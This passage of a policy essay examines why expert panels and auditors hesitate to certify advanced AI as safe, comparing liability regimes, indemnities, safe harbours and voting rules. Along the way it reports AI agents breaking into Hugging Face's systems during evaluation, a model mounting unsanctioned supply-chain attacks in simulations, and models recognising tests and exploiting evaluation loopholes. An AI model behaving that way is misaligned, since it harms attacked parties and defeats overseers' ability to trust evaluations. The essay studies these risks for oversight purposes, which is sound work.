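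The findings on accuracy apply less well to a panel on superintelligence, because they come from certifiers who could learn from their results. deHaan points out that the agencies had rated companies for more than a century but mortgage products for only about ten years before the crisis. The corporate ratings held up, while the mortgage ratings failed on a huge scale. The panel would have even less experience than the agencies had with mortgages. Jankowitsch and colleagues' result for complex companies supports the same conclusion. Extra liability improved judgments where investigation was affordable, but a panel that could not reduce its uncertainty by investigating further could protect itself only by refusing to certify.

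The Gujarat reforms also depend on having something to measure. Independent teams could return to a factory chimney within weeks and repeat the reading, but nobody can measure whether a superintelligence would have been safe. Independent teams could still repeat the tests on which a certificate relied, and a government could pay the panel from a central fund and choose its members without the developers' involvement. These measures would make it harder to certify a system on the basis of false test results, but they could not show whether the tests were the right ones.

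## What AI expert bodies are willing to sign today

No expert body yet has the job of certifying advanced AI as safe. Several already review the evidence or test new models, and the limits they put on their own statements give some idea of how they would respond if a government asked them for a verdict.

### Two international reviews

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the disclaimer to this year's International AI Safety Report that Yoshua Bengio has "ultimate responsibility" for it, but that it does not necessarily represent his views or those of any other contributor or supporting government. One person therefore answers for the text without anyone having to agree with all of it. This is sensible for a writing team of more than 30, because members don't have to defend each other's paragraphs. It would not work for a safety certificate, because people relying on one would want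 to know that somebody believed the system was safe.

The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave society exposed. It leaves the choice between these risks to the governments that asked for a shared account of the evidence.

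The UN's scientific panel on AI works under a similar restriction, but in its preliminary report of July 2026 it bluntly said it had found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and growing evidence that some already do. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision. The panel also warned that leading systems increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can produce misleading results.

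The co-chairs went a little further in public. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026) reports that his co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, told reporters no expert could promise that the most advanced systems would do as instructed. Both were describing current knowledge, and neither ruled out a different answer later.

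Ressa also said that the panel had required a broad scientific consensus before it included a finding. The *Statement on Superintelligence* uses almost the same words for its condition. In practice, the panel's meaning of consensus allows members to disagree with individual points. If a certificate for superintelligence adopted that meaning, a member could support the certificate while doubting one of the tests behind it. It is unclear whether the public would accept this as consensus.

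In September the panel published a brief on an incident that summer, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The United Nations press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) explains that the panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but did not treat that uncertainty as evidence that AI systems would stay controllable either. It concluded that stopping this incident gave no assurance about more capable agents, and that the traditional model of safeguarding was "unravelling". Although the panel avoids recommendations, its members seem quite willing to take a strong public position when the evidence points towards danger.

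### The British institute's tests

Britain's AI Security Institute tests leading models before and after release. In an early account of its methods, the institute, then called the AI Safety Institute (2024), wrote that "the goal is not to designate any system as 'safe'". It described its evaluations as preliminary and incomplete, in a field with almost no established standards. It gives developers feedback without guaranteeing its accuracy and accepts no responsibility for their release decisions.

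That wording is close to the "without responsibility" disclaimer that protected the bank in Hedley Byrne v Heller. It would help the institute if a hospital or an investor later claimed to have relied on a test. But organisations use such phrases routinely, so they are poor evidence that the prospect of a lawsuit shaped the institute's policy.

Ilott and Leung, the AI Security Institute's director and chief technology officer, repeated the position in *Our First Year*, by which time the institute had evaluated 16 models. They wrote that its tests were not "government safety certificates", that it never endorses a particular model as safe, and that AI companies are ultimately responsible for the safety of what they build. In a separate discussion of outside evaluators, the institute explained its caution by saying that the science was "too nascent" for independent tests to give confident assurance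 that a system is safe.

In *Safety first?*, published in May 2024, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute, argued that the British approach was failing to provide appropriate assurance. It wanted evaluators to work with sector regulators and test AI systems in the settings where people would use them. It also wanted the law to give evaluators powers, replacing the voluntary arrangement with companies. One practical advantage of the proposal is that a claim that a model is safe for sorting hospital referrals is much easier to check than a claim that it is safe in general. The proposal offers less help with superintelligence, because nobody could list its uses in advance.

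The AI Security Institute is willing to publish bad news about a named model. On 28 September 2026 it reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach their victims by tampering with software they depend on. The Next Web put the rate at 29.2% of runs, in tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off.

Testing alone would lead expert bodies to announce danger and never safety, even if they had no fear. A single attack proves that a model is capable of one, but a series of clean runs only puts an upper limit on how often attacks happen. If a model behaves well in n independent runs, we can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below roughly 3/n. At that confidence level, a thousand clean runs would rule out a failure rate above about 0.3%, and ruling out a rate above one in a million would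 take about three million.

Even that calculation assumes that the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Bengio, Clare and their colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from ordinary use, and that they exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. More test runs would not correct this error. Even an evaluator with no fear of blame would find it much easier to show that a model is unsafe than to show that it is safe.

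### Mandate, evidence or fear

In the statements above, the bodies give their mandates and the state of the science as reasons for not certifying, and both reasons have some merit. None of the bodies cites fear of blame.

The UN panel's mandate largely explains its position, since a panel that may not set rules could hardly declare a system safe enough to release. But governments can change that mandate. A July 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution allowed the Assembly to reconsider the panel's terms in a 2027 review. The panel has said in general terms that it is ready to take on new tasks from member states, but it did not mention certification.

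Weak evidence explains why the British institute would not clear the most capable models, but it does not fully explain why the institute never endorses any model. There might be very good evidence that a small, outdated model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and a body guided only by evidence could occasionally say so. The blanket rule fits better with the view that endorsing models is the companies' job, which is how Ilott and Leung describe the companies' responsibility. If that view is behind the rule, better science alone might not persuade the institute to sign.

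Fear could still influence experts without their admitting it, but little of the evidence here needs fear to explain it. Members of the UN panel have immunity for their official work, so they should worry less about the courts than most experts do, but their mandate prevents them from showing whether immunity would make them more willing to certify. The United Nations received more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries for the panel's 40 seats, so the risk of public blame has evidently not deterred experts from assessing AI. The number of applications does not indicate how many experts would have applied if the job had involved declaring AI safe.

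A clearer sign of an expert body's motive would be whether it said in advance what evidence would be enough for it to sign. Experts waiting for better tests could describe those tests, or at least the failures the tests would have to rule out. But those who feared blame would have reason to keep the standard vague, because a precise standard might be met and they would then be expected to sign.

### Developers' ratings of their own models

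Developers have access to the same science and do publish graded judgments. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rates the model's misalignment risk "low". A system card is a developer's account of a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and misalignment means that a model pursues goals its makers did not intend. Anthropic built the model, earns money from it and decides whether to release it, so it is more like the Pohang team, which judged its own drilling, than a panel of outside scientists.

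Calling a risk "low" is more cautious than calling a model "safe", and the L'Aquila judgments suggest that such caution can matter in court. But a company that calls a risk low and then offers the model to the public has in effect told its customers that the model is safe enough to use, which is certifying in the sense used here.

The rating doesn't specify how low the risk is. Most people would call both a 0.1% risk and a 3% risk low, but the difference could decide whether a technology is worth the danger. A company can therefore give an honest rating without settling whether others should accept the risk, and the rating would be difficult to prove wrong after an accident.

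Developers also place the burden of proof differently. According to Bengio, Clare and their colleagues, several companies found in 2025 that testing before release could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. The companies released the models with additional safeguards. An expert asked to certify the same models might have declined because nobody could rule out the danger. Twelve companies published or updated frameworks for managing such risks that year, but most of these commitments were voluntary, and a company can revise its own framework.

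METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, falls somewhere between the developers and the official bodies. In an August 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, it judged that the model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by greatly speeding up AI research, by copying itself and evading control, or by sabotaging its developer's work. The report shows that independent evaluators are sometimes willing to state a conclusion about risk.

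METR relied mainly on the argument that GPT-5 lacked the necessary abilities. Evaluators can make that argument with some confidence about a weak system, because abilities are easier to measure than intentions. It becomes harder to make as models improve, and evaluators could not make it about superintelligence. They would then have to argue that the system would not misuse its abilities or that people could stop it, and the UN panel finds no scientific guarantees for either claim.

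### The June 2026 restrictions

In June 2026 the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable, one of the most capable AI models, over security fears. The same month, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6, another of the most capable models, to a small set of American companies, apparently at the government's request. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* describes the order to Anthropic as the first of its kind. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the restrictions on Anthropic's models also applied to all foreign governments, including allies already using its Mythos model to find security flaws.

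Dean Ball, who had objected to the Statement's "until proven safe" clause, argued in *What Should Be Done* (2026) that a new executive order on voluntary testing had become a licensing system in practice, and that nobody knew how to get a licence. Officials could not say what precautions would satisfy them. Ball concluded that they would refuse every request to release a model to the general public until some standard gave them a sense that the models were safe.

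He attributed this to the missing standard and a shortage of expertise, rather than to fear of blame. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, had reportedly spent much of the crisis under an order to stop work, and senior officials had dismissed its new head within days. Officials who cannot judge a model may refuse because they have no grounds for agreeing. That would look the same from outside as refusing out of fear, but training and a published standard would do more to fix it than legal protection would.

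Ball had an interest in the outcome. He advised the White House in 2025, then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, and announced in June 2026 that he was moving to OpenAI, according to a profile by Page in The Free Press. The think tank published his essay on 26 June, when OpenAI was one of the two companies affected. Ball wrote that the essay did not represent OpenAI's views, but he listed the costs of delay to companies like OpenAI, which earn back much of the cost of training a model in the first few months after release. He also called the government's concerns serious and legitimate, which an industry lobbyist would have been less likely to do.

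The following months did not bear out a permanent "no". 9to5Mac reported Anthropic's release of Fable 5.1 on 1 September, less than ten weeks after the essay. Two days later, according to AFP, OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra, first to selected customers and then to ordinary subscribers. These dates don't show exactly how long the original restrictions lasted, because these were newer models and the companies may have improved their safeguards. But officials who always refused would presumably have stopped these models too, especially Astra, which OpenAI considered more dangerous in cyber-attacks than anything it had released before.

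Ball could reply that he had predicted refusal only until a standard existed. He also expected the confusion to last a few months, which is about what happened. His narrower complaint is stronger, since a company cannot plan around unwritten requirements. He said elsewhere that officials had imposed export controls on frontier models "with about 90 minutes' notice" (The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*). The episode also does not show that uncertain officials approve dangerous things, since they may have learned enough over the summer to change their minds for good reasons.

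It was also a mild test. The officials were judging products that companies had already built, and large investments depended on selling them. Refusal hurt those companies within weeks, and they had easy access to the White House. Under a ban on superintelligence, there would be no finished product and perhaps no company allowed to make one, so refusal could continue for much longer before anyone influential complained.

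Ball also argued that "you cannot purely think your way to safety," because developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model. If he is right, a ban that lasts until scientists know how to make superintelligence safe would prevent them from learning how. Experience with weaker systems might fill part of the gap. But the UN panel's September brief leaves open whether today's safeguards will work once AI agents can understand them and plan around them. If they don't, that experience could mislead certifiers. Learning by release is also a poor method for any system whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it.

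### Pressure to approve

Evaluators who depend on a developer's cooperation have a reason to soften their criticism, because the company can refuse to share its next model or share it too late for thorough testing. In its GPT-5 report, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the text because the company had supplied sensitive information. Readers cannot rule out that someone removed a criticism, although the requirement does not prove it. METR deserves some credit for disclosing the requirement.

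Official bodies face a similar problem. The British institute publishes only some of its results and withholds commercially or nationally sensitive material. In the United States, administration officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety. An evaluator in that position could reach an accurate conclusion that never helps anyone outside the government.

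Evaluators sometimes publish findings that are unwelcome publicity for a company whose cooperation they need, as two have done with OpenAI. The British institute published its findings on Astra within a month of the model's launch. After investigating the Hugging Face attack, METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had taken part. It isn't possible to tell from published criticism how much other criticism went unpublished.

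Private auditors would be under more direct pressure, because they need customers as well as access. Keller Scholl, who writes on AI policy, argues that auditors competing for business will favour speed over safety. A developer racing its competitors loses money with every week of testing, so it has reason to choose the fastest auditor. A careful auditor then has to hurry or lose the work, even if nobody asks for a dishonest report. The engineers at Brumadinho and the pollution auditors in Gujarat seem to have faced a similar choice.

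Under Ball's own remedy, as SmarterX summarises it, the government would certify independent auditors to check each AI company against the safety framework that the company itself had published. This would replace an unexplained "no" with a question auditors could answer, which is whether the company had followed its framework. But a company could write an undemanding framework and pass an honest audit. Government certification could discourage outright carelessness among auditors, but it would not remove Scholl's worry if developers still chose among the certified auditors.

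An unpaid scientist has almost nothing to lose by declining to certify a system, but an auditor may lose a client. If a law ending a ban on superintelligence accepted a certificate from either, developers would go to the auditors, and the scientists' reluctance would no longer restrain them.

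## Protections that could offset the fear of blame

A scientist who gains nothing from signing a safety certificate might still sign if the personal risk were small. Governments have usually tried to reduce that risk by covering the cost of lawsuits, because financial exposure is the easiest kind to transfer.

### Indemnities and compensation funds

In February 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a flu strain that seemed related to the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and the US government decided to vaccinate the whole country. Insurers refused to cover the manufacturers against claims over the vaccine, so the manufacturers would not release it. In August Congress made the United States the defendant in any injury claim, but allowed it to recover its costs from a negligent manufacturer. Vaccinations began seven weeks later, on 1 October.

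The indemnity worked quickly, but the pandemic never came, and the vaccine gave about one in 100,000 recipients Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. The government stopped the programme in December, after more than 40 million vaccinations. It later received about 4,000 claims and paid roughly $90 million. David Sencer, who had recommended the programme as director of the Center for Disease Control, lost his job soon after a new president took office, which an indemnity for legal costs could not prevent.

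Congress set up a permanent scheme for childhood vaccines in 1986, after lawsuits over the whooping cough vaccine had driven several manufacturers out of the market. An injured person claims first from a federal fund, without having to prove that anyone was careless. If the injury is on an official table and began within the listed time, the law presumes that the vaccine caused it. A tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease prevented pays for the awards, and compensation for pain and suffering is capped at $250,000. The scheme is generally credited with keeping the remaining manufacturers in business, though most of those that had left did not return.

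A fund for AI similar to the one for vaccine injuries, paid for by a levy on developers, would compensate victims without a trial over whether the certifiers had been careless. It might also reduce the pressure for prosecutions in countries like Italy, where victims can claim damages within a criminal trial. But the vaccine fund relies on a table of injuries, which doctors can draw up only if they know which injuries tend to follow which vaccines. Officials could perhaps draw up a similar table for crashes of AI-driven vehicles, but not for a technology that nobody has built.

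The usual objection to indemnity is that people take less care when someone else pays. In 2011 the US Supreme Court held that the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 barred claims that a vaccine's design was unsafe. Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that this left nobody to make manufacturers improve their designs as science advanced. The 1976 swine flu vaccine scheme partly avoided this problem, because the government could still sue a negligent manufacturer. An indemnity for AI certifiers could likewise exclude deception and gross negligence. Certifiers would then have to trust a court to distinguish ordinary negligence from gross negligence after a disaster, and research on hindsight bias gives them some reason to doubt that it would.

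An insurer could also enforce careful practice. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer, owned by the frontier AI companies it covers, that would enforce standards and review incidents with its members' money at stake. It would insure developers, not certifiers, but its inspectors would in effect be certifiers, and their employer would bear losses that resulted from their leniency.

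Both American schemes protected companies that made a product and the people who administered it. British building assessors after the Grenfell Tower fire are a closer parallel to a safety panel. The fire, which killed 72 people in London in June 2017, spread through combustible cladding. From December 2019, mortgage lenders seeking reassurance about other blocks asked for a form, EWS1, on which a qualified professional gave an opinion on the external wall. Many owners could not sell or remortgage without one. Few professionals would sign, partly because few had the expertise and partly because their insurers had excluded fire safety from their policies.

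Ministers promised state-backed insurance for these assessors in February 2021, and the scheme opened in 2022. It is hard to tell whether assessors returned because of it. A new code of practice in January 2022 gave them a standard method for judging the risk from a wall, and any rise in signatures could have come from the code as much as from the insurance. Demand for the forms was also changing. In the same month, the government withdrew advice that had encouraged lenders to ask for checks on lower buildings, and at the end of the year several large lenders agreed to lend on some affected flats without a form.

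The swine flu manufacturers are therefore the better evidence that liability cover brings people back, but they also had a government contract as a reason to return. A professor on an AI panel would not have that incentive. The British case also suggests that certifiers may want an agreed method as much as insurance.

### Narrower criminal liability

Only a change in criminal law can reduce the risk of prison, and the L'Aquila case gave Italy a strong reason to change its law. The Supreme Court's 2015 ruling and the rewording of the civil protection law during the trial most clearly narrowed the legal exposure of scientists who advise on earthquakes. A new civil protection code in 2018 reorganised officials' duties but kept the ordinary offence of causing death by negligence.

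Italy's parliament did more to protect doctors. Under a 2017 law, a doctor who causes death or injury through lack of skill cannot be punished if they followed official guidelines that suited the patient's case. The Supreme Court soon limited this protection to slight errors in carrying out the guidelines. During the COVID-19 emergency, parliament went further and limited health workers' criminal liability to gross negligence. It told judges to consider the limited knowledge of the disease at the time and shortages of staff and equipment.

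The 2017 rule would do little for AI certifiers because they have no official guidelines to follow. The emergency rule fits them better because it allows leniency when scientific knowledge is lacking. A country could apply it to a panel judging a new kind of AI while still prosecuting members who hid a result or never read the evidence.

Relatives of people killed by a wrongly certified system could fairly object that this protection asks the least of experts when the danger is greatest. A panel that recognizes how little it knows can always refuse to certify, while a doctor with a dying patient has no such option. The objection is strong if the panel can refuse without harming anyone. It is weaker if refusal could also lead to deaths, for example because a less careful project elsewhere would go ahead.

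Experts who fear the proceedings more than the verdict would gain more from a rule requiring prosecutors to show evidence of gross negligence before bringing a charge than from a higher threshold for conviction. A higher threshold would not spare them years of proceedings like those the L'Aquila scientists went through.

### California's change of mind

California considered a safe harbour for AI developers in 2025 and then enacted something much weaker. The safe harbour bill, SB 813, was originally about occupational therapy. An amendment added its AI provisions on 26 March 2025, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813 Latest Draft* (2025).

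That version would have had the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models and applications. A developer sued over an injury or property damage could have defended itself by showing that the product was certified at the time. The defence did not cover intentional misconduct. Developers would have had to exercise "heightened care" to earn the certificate, so supporters could argue that the bill required more of them than ordinary negligence law does.

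Legislative staff argued in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) that immunity removes a reason to be careful and makes injured people absorb losses for which they are not responsible. They also pointed out that the bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become a certifier and expected only a handful of bodies to qualify. Under the bill, certifiers would have audited their own independence from the industry. Its opponents included the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, which usually disagree about liability.

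The defence protected the developer but would probably have increased the certifier's legal exposure, because a victim who could not recover from the developer would have had a stronger reason to sue the certifier. The attorney general could also have revoked the designation of even a careful certifier if a model it had certified caused significant harm. A cautious body might have responded by certifying only the lowest-risk products.

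The bill stalled in May 2025. Its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, amended it in January 2026, and the Senate passed it by 31 votes to 7 that month, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*. Governor Gavin Newsom signed a further revised version on 9 September. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an auditor's check of the system against the law's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A jury may treat the audit as evidence of care and still find the developer negligent.

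The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, also rules out any state endorsement of an AI system. Developers do not have to undergo an audit, and failing to meet one of the law's standards does not by itself create liability. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes the framework as voluntary.

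Auditors gain little legal protection from this. The provision about evidence applies when someone alleges that a defendant's "development, modification, or use" of AI caused harm, and an auditor normally does none of these. A patient who sued an auditor would rely on the ordinary law of negligence. But the law did drop the rule that a certifier could lose its status because of a harmful outcome. California must consider six grounds for suspending or removing an approved auditor, including conflicts of interest, false statements and poor records, and none of them is that an audited system later hurt someone.

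A companion law, AB 1405, requires auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A full file could help an honest auditor show what was known at the time, though a claimant's lawyer would also search it for a single worrying result.

### Shielding auditors instead of developers

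An earlier Californian proposal would protect the people who test AI systems. A 2025 report commissioned by Newsom found that AI companies discourage safety research by implicitly threatening to ban independent researchers. Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* describes the report's suggested remedy as a "safe harbor for independent AI evaluation".

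Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) work out such a protection in more detail in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They observe that auditors usually have far less money than developers and could face liability out of proportion to their fees. An auditor might then sensibly decline the highest-risk systems, where an independent check matters most. They give the example of an auditor who fears that a company will sue over honest findings that hurt its sales or share price.

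That example concerns a critical report, whereas most of the cases that frighten scientists began with a reassuring one. Many of the paper's conditions also fit critics better. Protected testers would have to work under disclosed rules, report weaknesses responsibly and not misuse confidential material, and developers could not suspend their accounts for legitimate tests. These rules would make it easier to announce that a model is dangerous, but scientists who announce that one is safe would also need protection against claims by injured members of the public.

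Brundage and colleagues reject blanket immunity for auditors and would require them to show that they had followed established best practices, if necessary after a dispute had begun. They also warn against a liability gap, in which neither the developer nor the auditor is liable for harm within the scope of the audit. A patient injured by an audited system in a hospital would then bear the whole loss. The table compares who could be liable under each arrangement.

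| Arrangement | Claim against the developer | Claim against the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Blocked if the product was certified, except for intentional misconduct | Possible under ordinary law |
| SB 813 as signed | Possible, with the audit as evidence | Possible under ordinary law |
| Conditional safe harbour for auditors | Possible | Possible only if the auditor broke the conditions |
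| Protection for both | Blocked | Blocked |

The third arrangement seems the best of the four for a private auditor. The developer profits from the system, can change it and usually has more money, so it makes sense for the developer to remain liable. The difficulty is that AI auditors have few settled "best practices" to follow. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a new oversight body, modelled on the one that supervises American financial auditors, could set the standards in advance.

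The paper has more than forty authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, who do not necessarily endorse every claim in it. Several others work for organisations that audit AI or might do so, such as METR and Fathom, and would benefit from the protection. The paper is nonetheless sceptical of shields for developers, and says a broad shield granted in return for shallow audits would leave almost everyone worse off.

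California may soon require the audits that SB 813 left voluntary. Nine days after signing the law, Newsom ordered experts to recommend stronger rules, and the state published their report on 18 November. It proposes state safety standards, mandatory independent testing throughout training and use, and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

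It would also have the state license auditors and revoke the licences of any that lacked independence or expertise. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* adds that the state might assign auditors to companies, much as the researchers did in Gujarat. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies they test. Auditors assigned by the state would have less reason to please developers, but the risk of losing their licences would give them a reason to please the state, which could push them towards leniency or refusal depending on what the governor wanted.

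State standards could give AI auditors something definite to certify, as the new code of practice did for building assessors. Another recommendation would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees. That might help an outside tester who reports a danger, but it would not protect one who honestly concludes that a system is safe.

These are still proposals. *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026) reports that by 1 December four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report, and that Newsom planned another executive order to prepare state agencies for them. His successor, Xavier Becerra, called the report "a starting point" and promised to put independent verification into law.

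### Scientists estimate and officials decide

Other protections would change what governments ask experts to sign, without changing the experts' liability. After the L'Aquila earthquake, the Italian government asked an international commission of seismologists how to handle earthquake warnings in future. The commission recommended regular forecasts stated as probabilities, and a clear separation between the scientists who estimate the danger and the officials who decide what to do. INGV, the national geophysics institute, later built a system that recalculates the chance of earthquakes across Italy at least once a week. A run of tremors can raise the chance of a strong earthquake in the coming week a hundredfold and still leave it below 1%. The authorities then decide whether that chance justifies closing schools.

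An AI panel could report an estimated risk of catastrophe, say 0.1% to 3%, and a parliament could vote on whether to accept it. The panel's members would then be assessing the risk rather than certifying the technology as safe. Politicians answer both to voters who want the benefits and to voters who fear the risks, so they have more reason than scientists to consider what would be lost by refusing the technology.

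Vague words can hide disagreement among experts. In 1976 the US government's flu advisers supported mass vaccination without stating how likely a pandemic was, and a later official review found that their private estimates had ranged from about 2% to 20%. If President Ford had seen those numbers, he might have chosen differently, perhaps by stockpiling the vaccine until the virus spread.

An expert who is asked for a probability can still guard against blame by reporting a higher one. After the first L'Aquila verdict, Italy's civil protection department feared that experts would do this. Structured expert elicitation partly corrects for it. Each expert first gives ranges for quantities in the field whose true values the organisers already know. The organisers then give more weight in the final estimate to experts whose ranges are narrow and contain the true value about as often as they claim,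 so an expert who always exaggerates the danger to be safe loses influence. Scientists advising on the volcano on Montserrat have used such a method since the 1990s.

The method would work less well for superintelligence. Organisers could test AI researchers on how current models will score in next month's evaluations, but researchers who do well on those questions might have no special insight into a system far beyond any current model. The panel's estimate would still be more informative than a bare refusal, particularly if the panel published the full range of opinion.

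Officials may also try to shift responsibility back to the scientists. A minister who accepted a 3% risk could say after a disaster that the scientists had approved the system. The law could make this harder by requiring the government to publish the highest risk it would accept and why, and to put that figure to a vote. As Finke's treaty example showed, an estimate becomes a certificate once a fixed threshold decides the outcome, so the legislature should vote on each case instead of letting the panel's number trigger approval.

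### Votes and dissent

If a law required a collective verdict, a supermajority rule would stop one frightened or stubborn member from blocking it. But it would also let individual members leave the signing to others, which a unanimity rule prevents. The law would also have to specify what the members vote on. Suppose a panel of forty must find that a system meets four safety conditions, with thirty votes needed for each. Ten members believe the system fails the first condition, a different ten believe it fails the second, and so on. Every condition passes with thirty votes, yet every member believes the system fails one of them. A final vote on the system as a whole would reveal this.

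Putting dissent on record can protect people who refuse to certify a technology as safe. On the night before the space shuttle Challenger's last launch in January 1986, Allan McDonald, an engineer with the company that made its booster rockets, refused to sign the recommendation to launch because he thought the cold made the boosters unsafe. A manager signed in his place. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after take-off, killing all seven people on board. McDonald's employer sidelined him after he told investigators what had happened, but members of Congress intervened, and he later led the redesign of the boosters.

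A record of who objected would increase the fear of blame among members who vote to certify, because reporters and prosecutors could use it to identify them. Publishing the reasons for each view immediately and the names several years later would reduce that fear, but it would also make it harder to hold a careless member to account, and names tend to leak. McDonald's case also suggests that if an expert refuses to sign, nobody should be able to substitute a more willing colleague's signature.

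### Checking refusals as well as clearances

Refusing will remain the safer choice for certifiers unless someone reviews refusals too. When a panel refuses to certify a technology, a law could require it to state what evidence would change its mind and by what date it will look again. The law could also require a second panel to review a random sample of approvals and refusals, similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, without knowing the first panel's verdict or what happened afterwards.

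Deadlines are a cruder way to discourage needless refusal. In 1992 the US Congress gave the drug regulator deadlines for reviewing applications and funded more staff through company fees. Reviews became faster, but researchers later found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to run into serious safety problems. An AI panel might also sign just to meet a deadline. Requiring an explanation by a certain date would be safer than requiring a decision.

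Certifiers also need a safe way to withdraw an approval. A person who notices a flaw in their own certificate has reason to keep quiet, since withdrawing it draws attention to the mistake. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. A pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, though not for a crime or an accident. A safe harbour for certifiers who promptly withdrew a doubtful certificate would reward them for speaking up while someone could still switch the system off. Brundage and colleagues would make some withdrawals automatic by having every audit list its assumptions and lapse when one of them no longer holds.

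### Prison, money, reputation and conscience

Different experts fear different consequences, so a protection that reassures one may mean nothing to another.

| Protection | Prison | Money | Reputation | Conscience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity or no-fault fund | No | Yes | No | Slightly, since victims receive something |
| Liability only for gross negligence | Partly, in criminal law | Only if it also covers civil claims | No | No |
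| Conditional safe harbour | Only if it covers criminal charges | Yes, if the certifier met the conditions | Partly | No |
| Scientists estimate, officials decide | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Supermajority vote | No | No | Partly, by spreading blame | Partly |
| Recorded dissent | For dissenters | For dissenters | For dissenters | Not always |
| Review of the process before release | As evidence of care | As evidence of care | Partly | Partly |
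| Scrutiny of refusals | No | No | Makes refusing less safe | Draws attention to people who would benefit |

Financial liability is the easiest risk to protect scientists from, and it may matter least to many of them, since an employer or the state would often pay anyway. Reputation is much harder to protect. An indemnity doesn't stop politicians and newspapers from blaming a scientist, and Sencer's successors at the CDC could see that the government had protected vaccine makers from liability but still dismissed him. A published review of the panel's reasoning, completed before the technology's release, would at least give an honest expert evidence to cite in their defense.

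Legal protection can do little to relieve guilt. Bob Ebeling, another of the engineers who had argued against launching Challenger, said thirty years later that he still blamed himself. He felt this way even though his warning was right, so an expert who wrongly certified a technology as safe could hardly expect an indemnity to help. It would also be undesirable to free certifiers altogether from worry about causing harm, because concern for possible victims is what makes a legally protected expert careful.

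Schemes that pay victims work only if there are survivors, courts and a working treasury. California's proposed shutdown power would work only if officials noticed the danger in time and the system stopped when ordered to. After an irreversible catastrophe, nobody could compensate the victims, withdraw the certificate or learn from the panel's error. A government could postpone that risk by letting developers proceed in small steps, with a new certificate for each and a tested way to shut the system down. Certifiers would then face smaller decisions, most of which others could reverse. Eventually, though, they would have to judge a system that people might not be able to switch off, and no indemnity or safe harbour would make an error in that judgement easier to repair.
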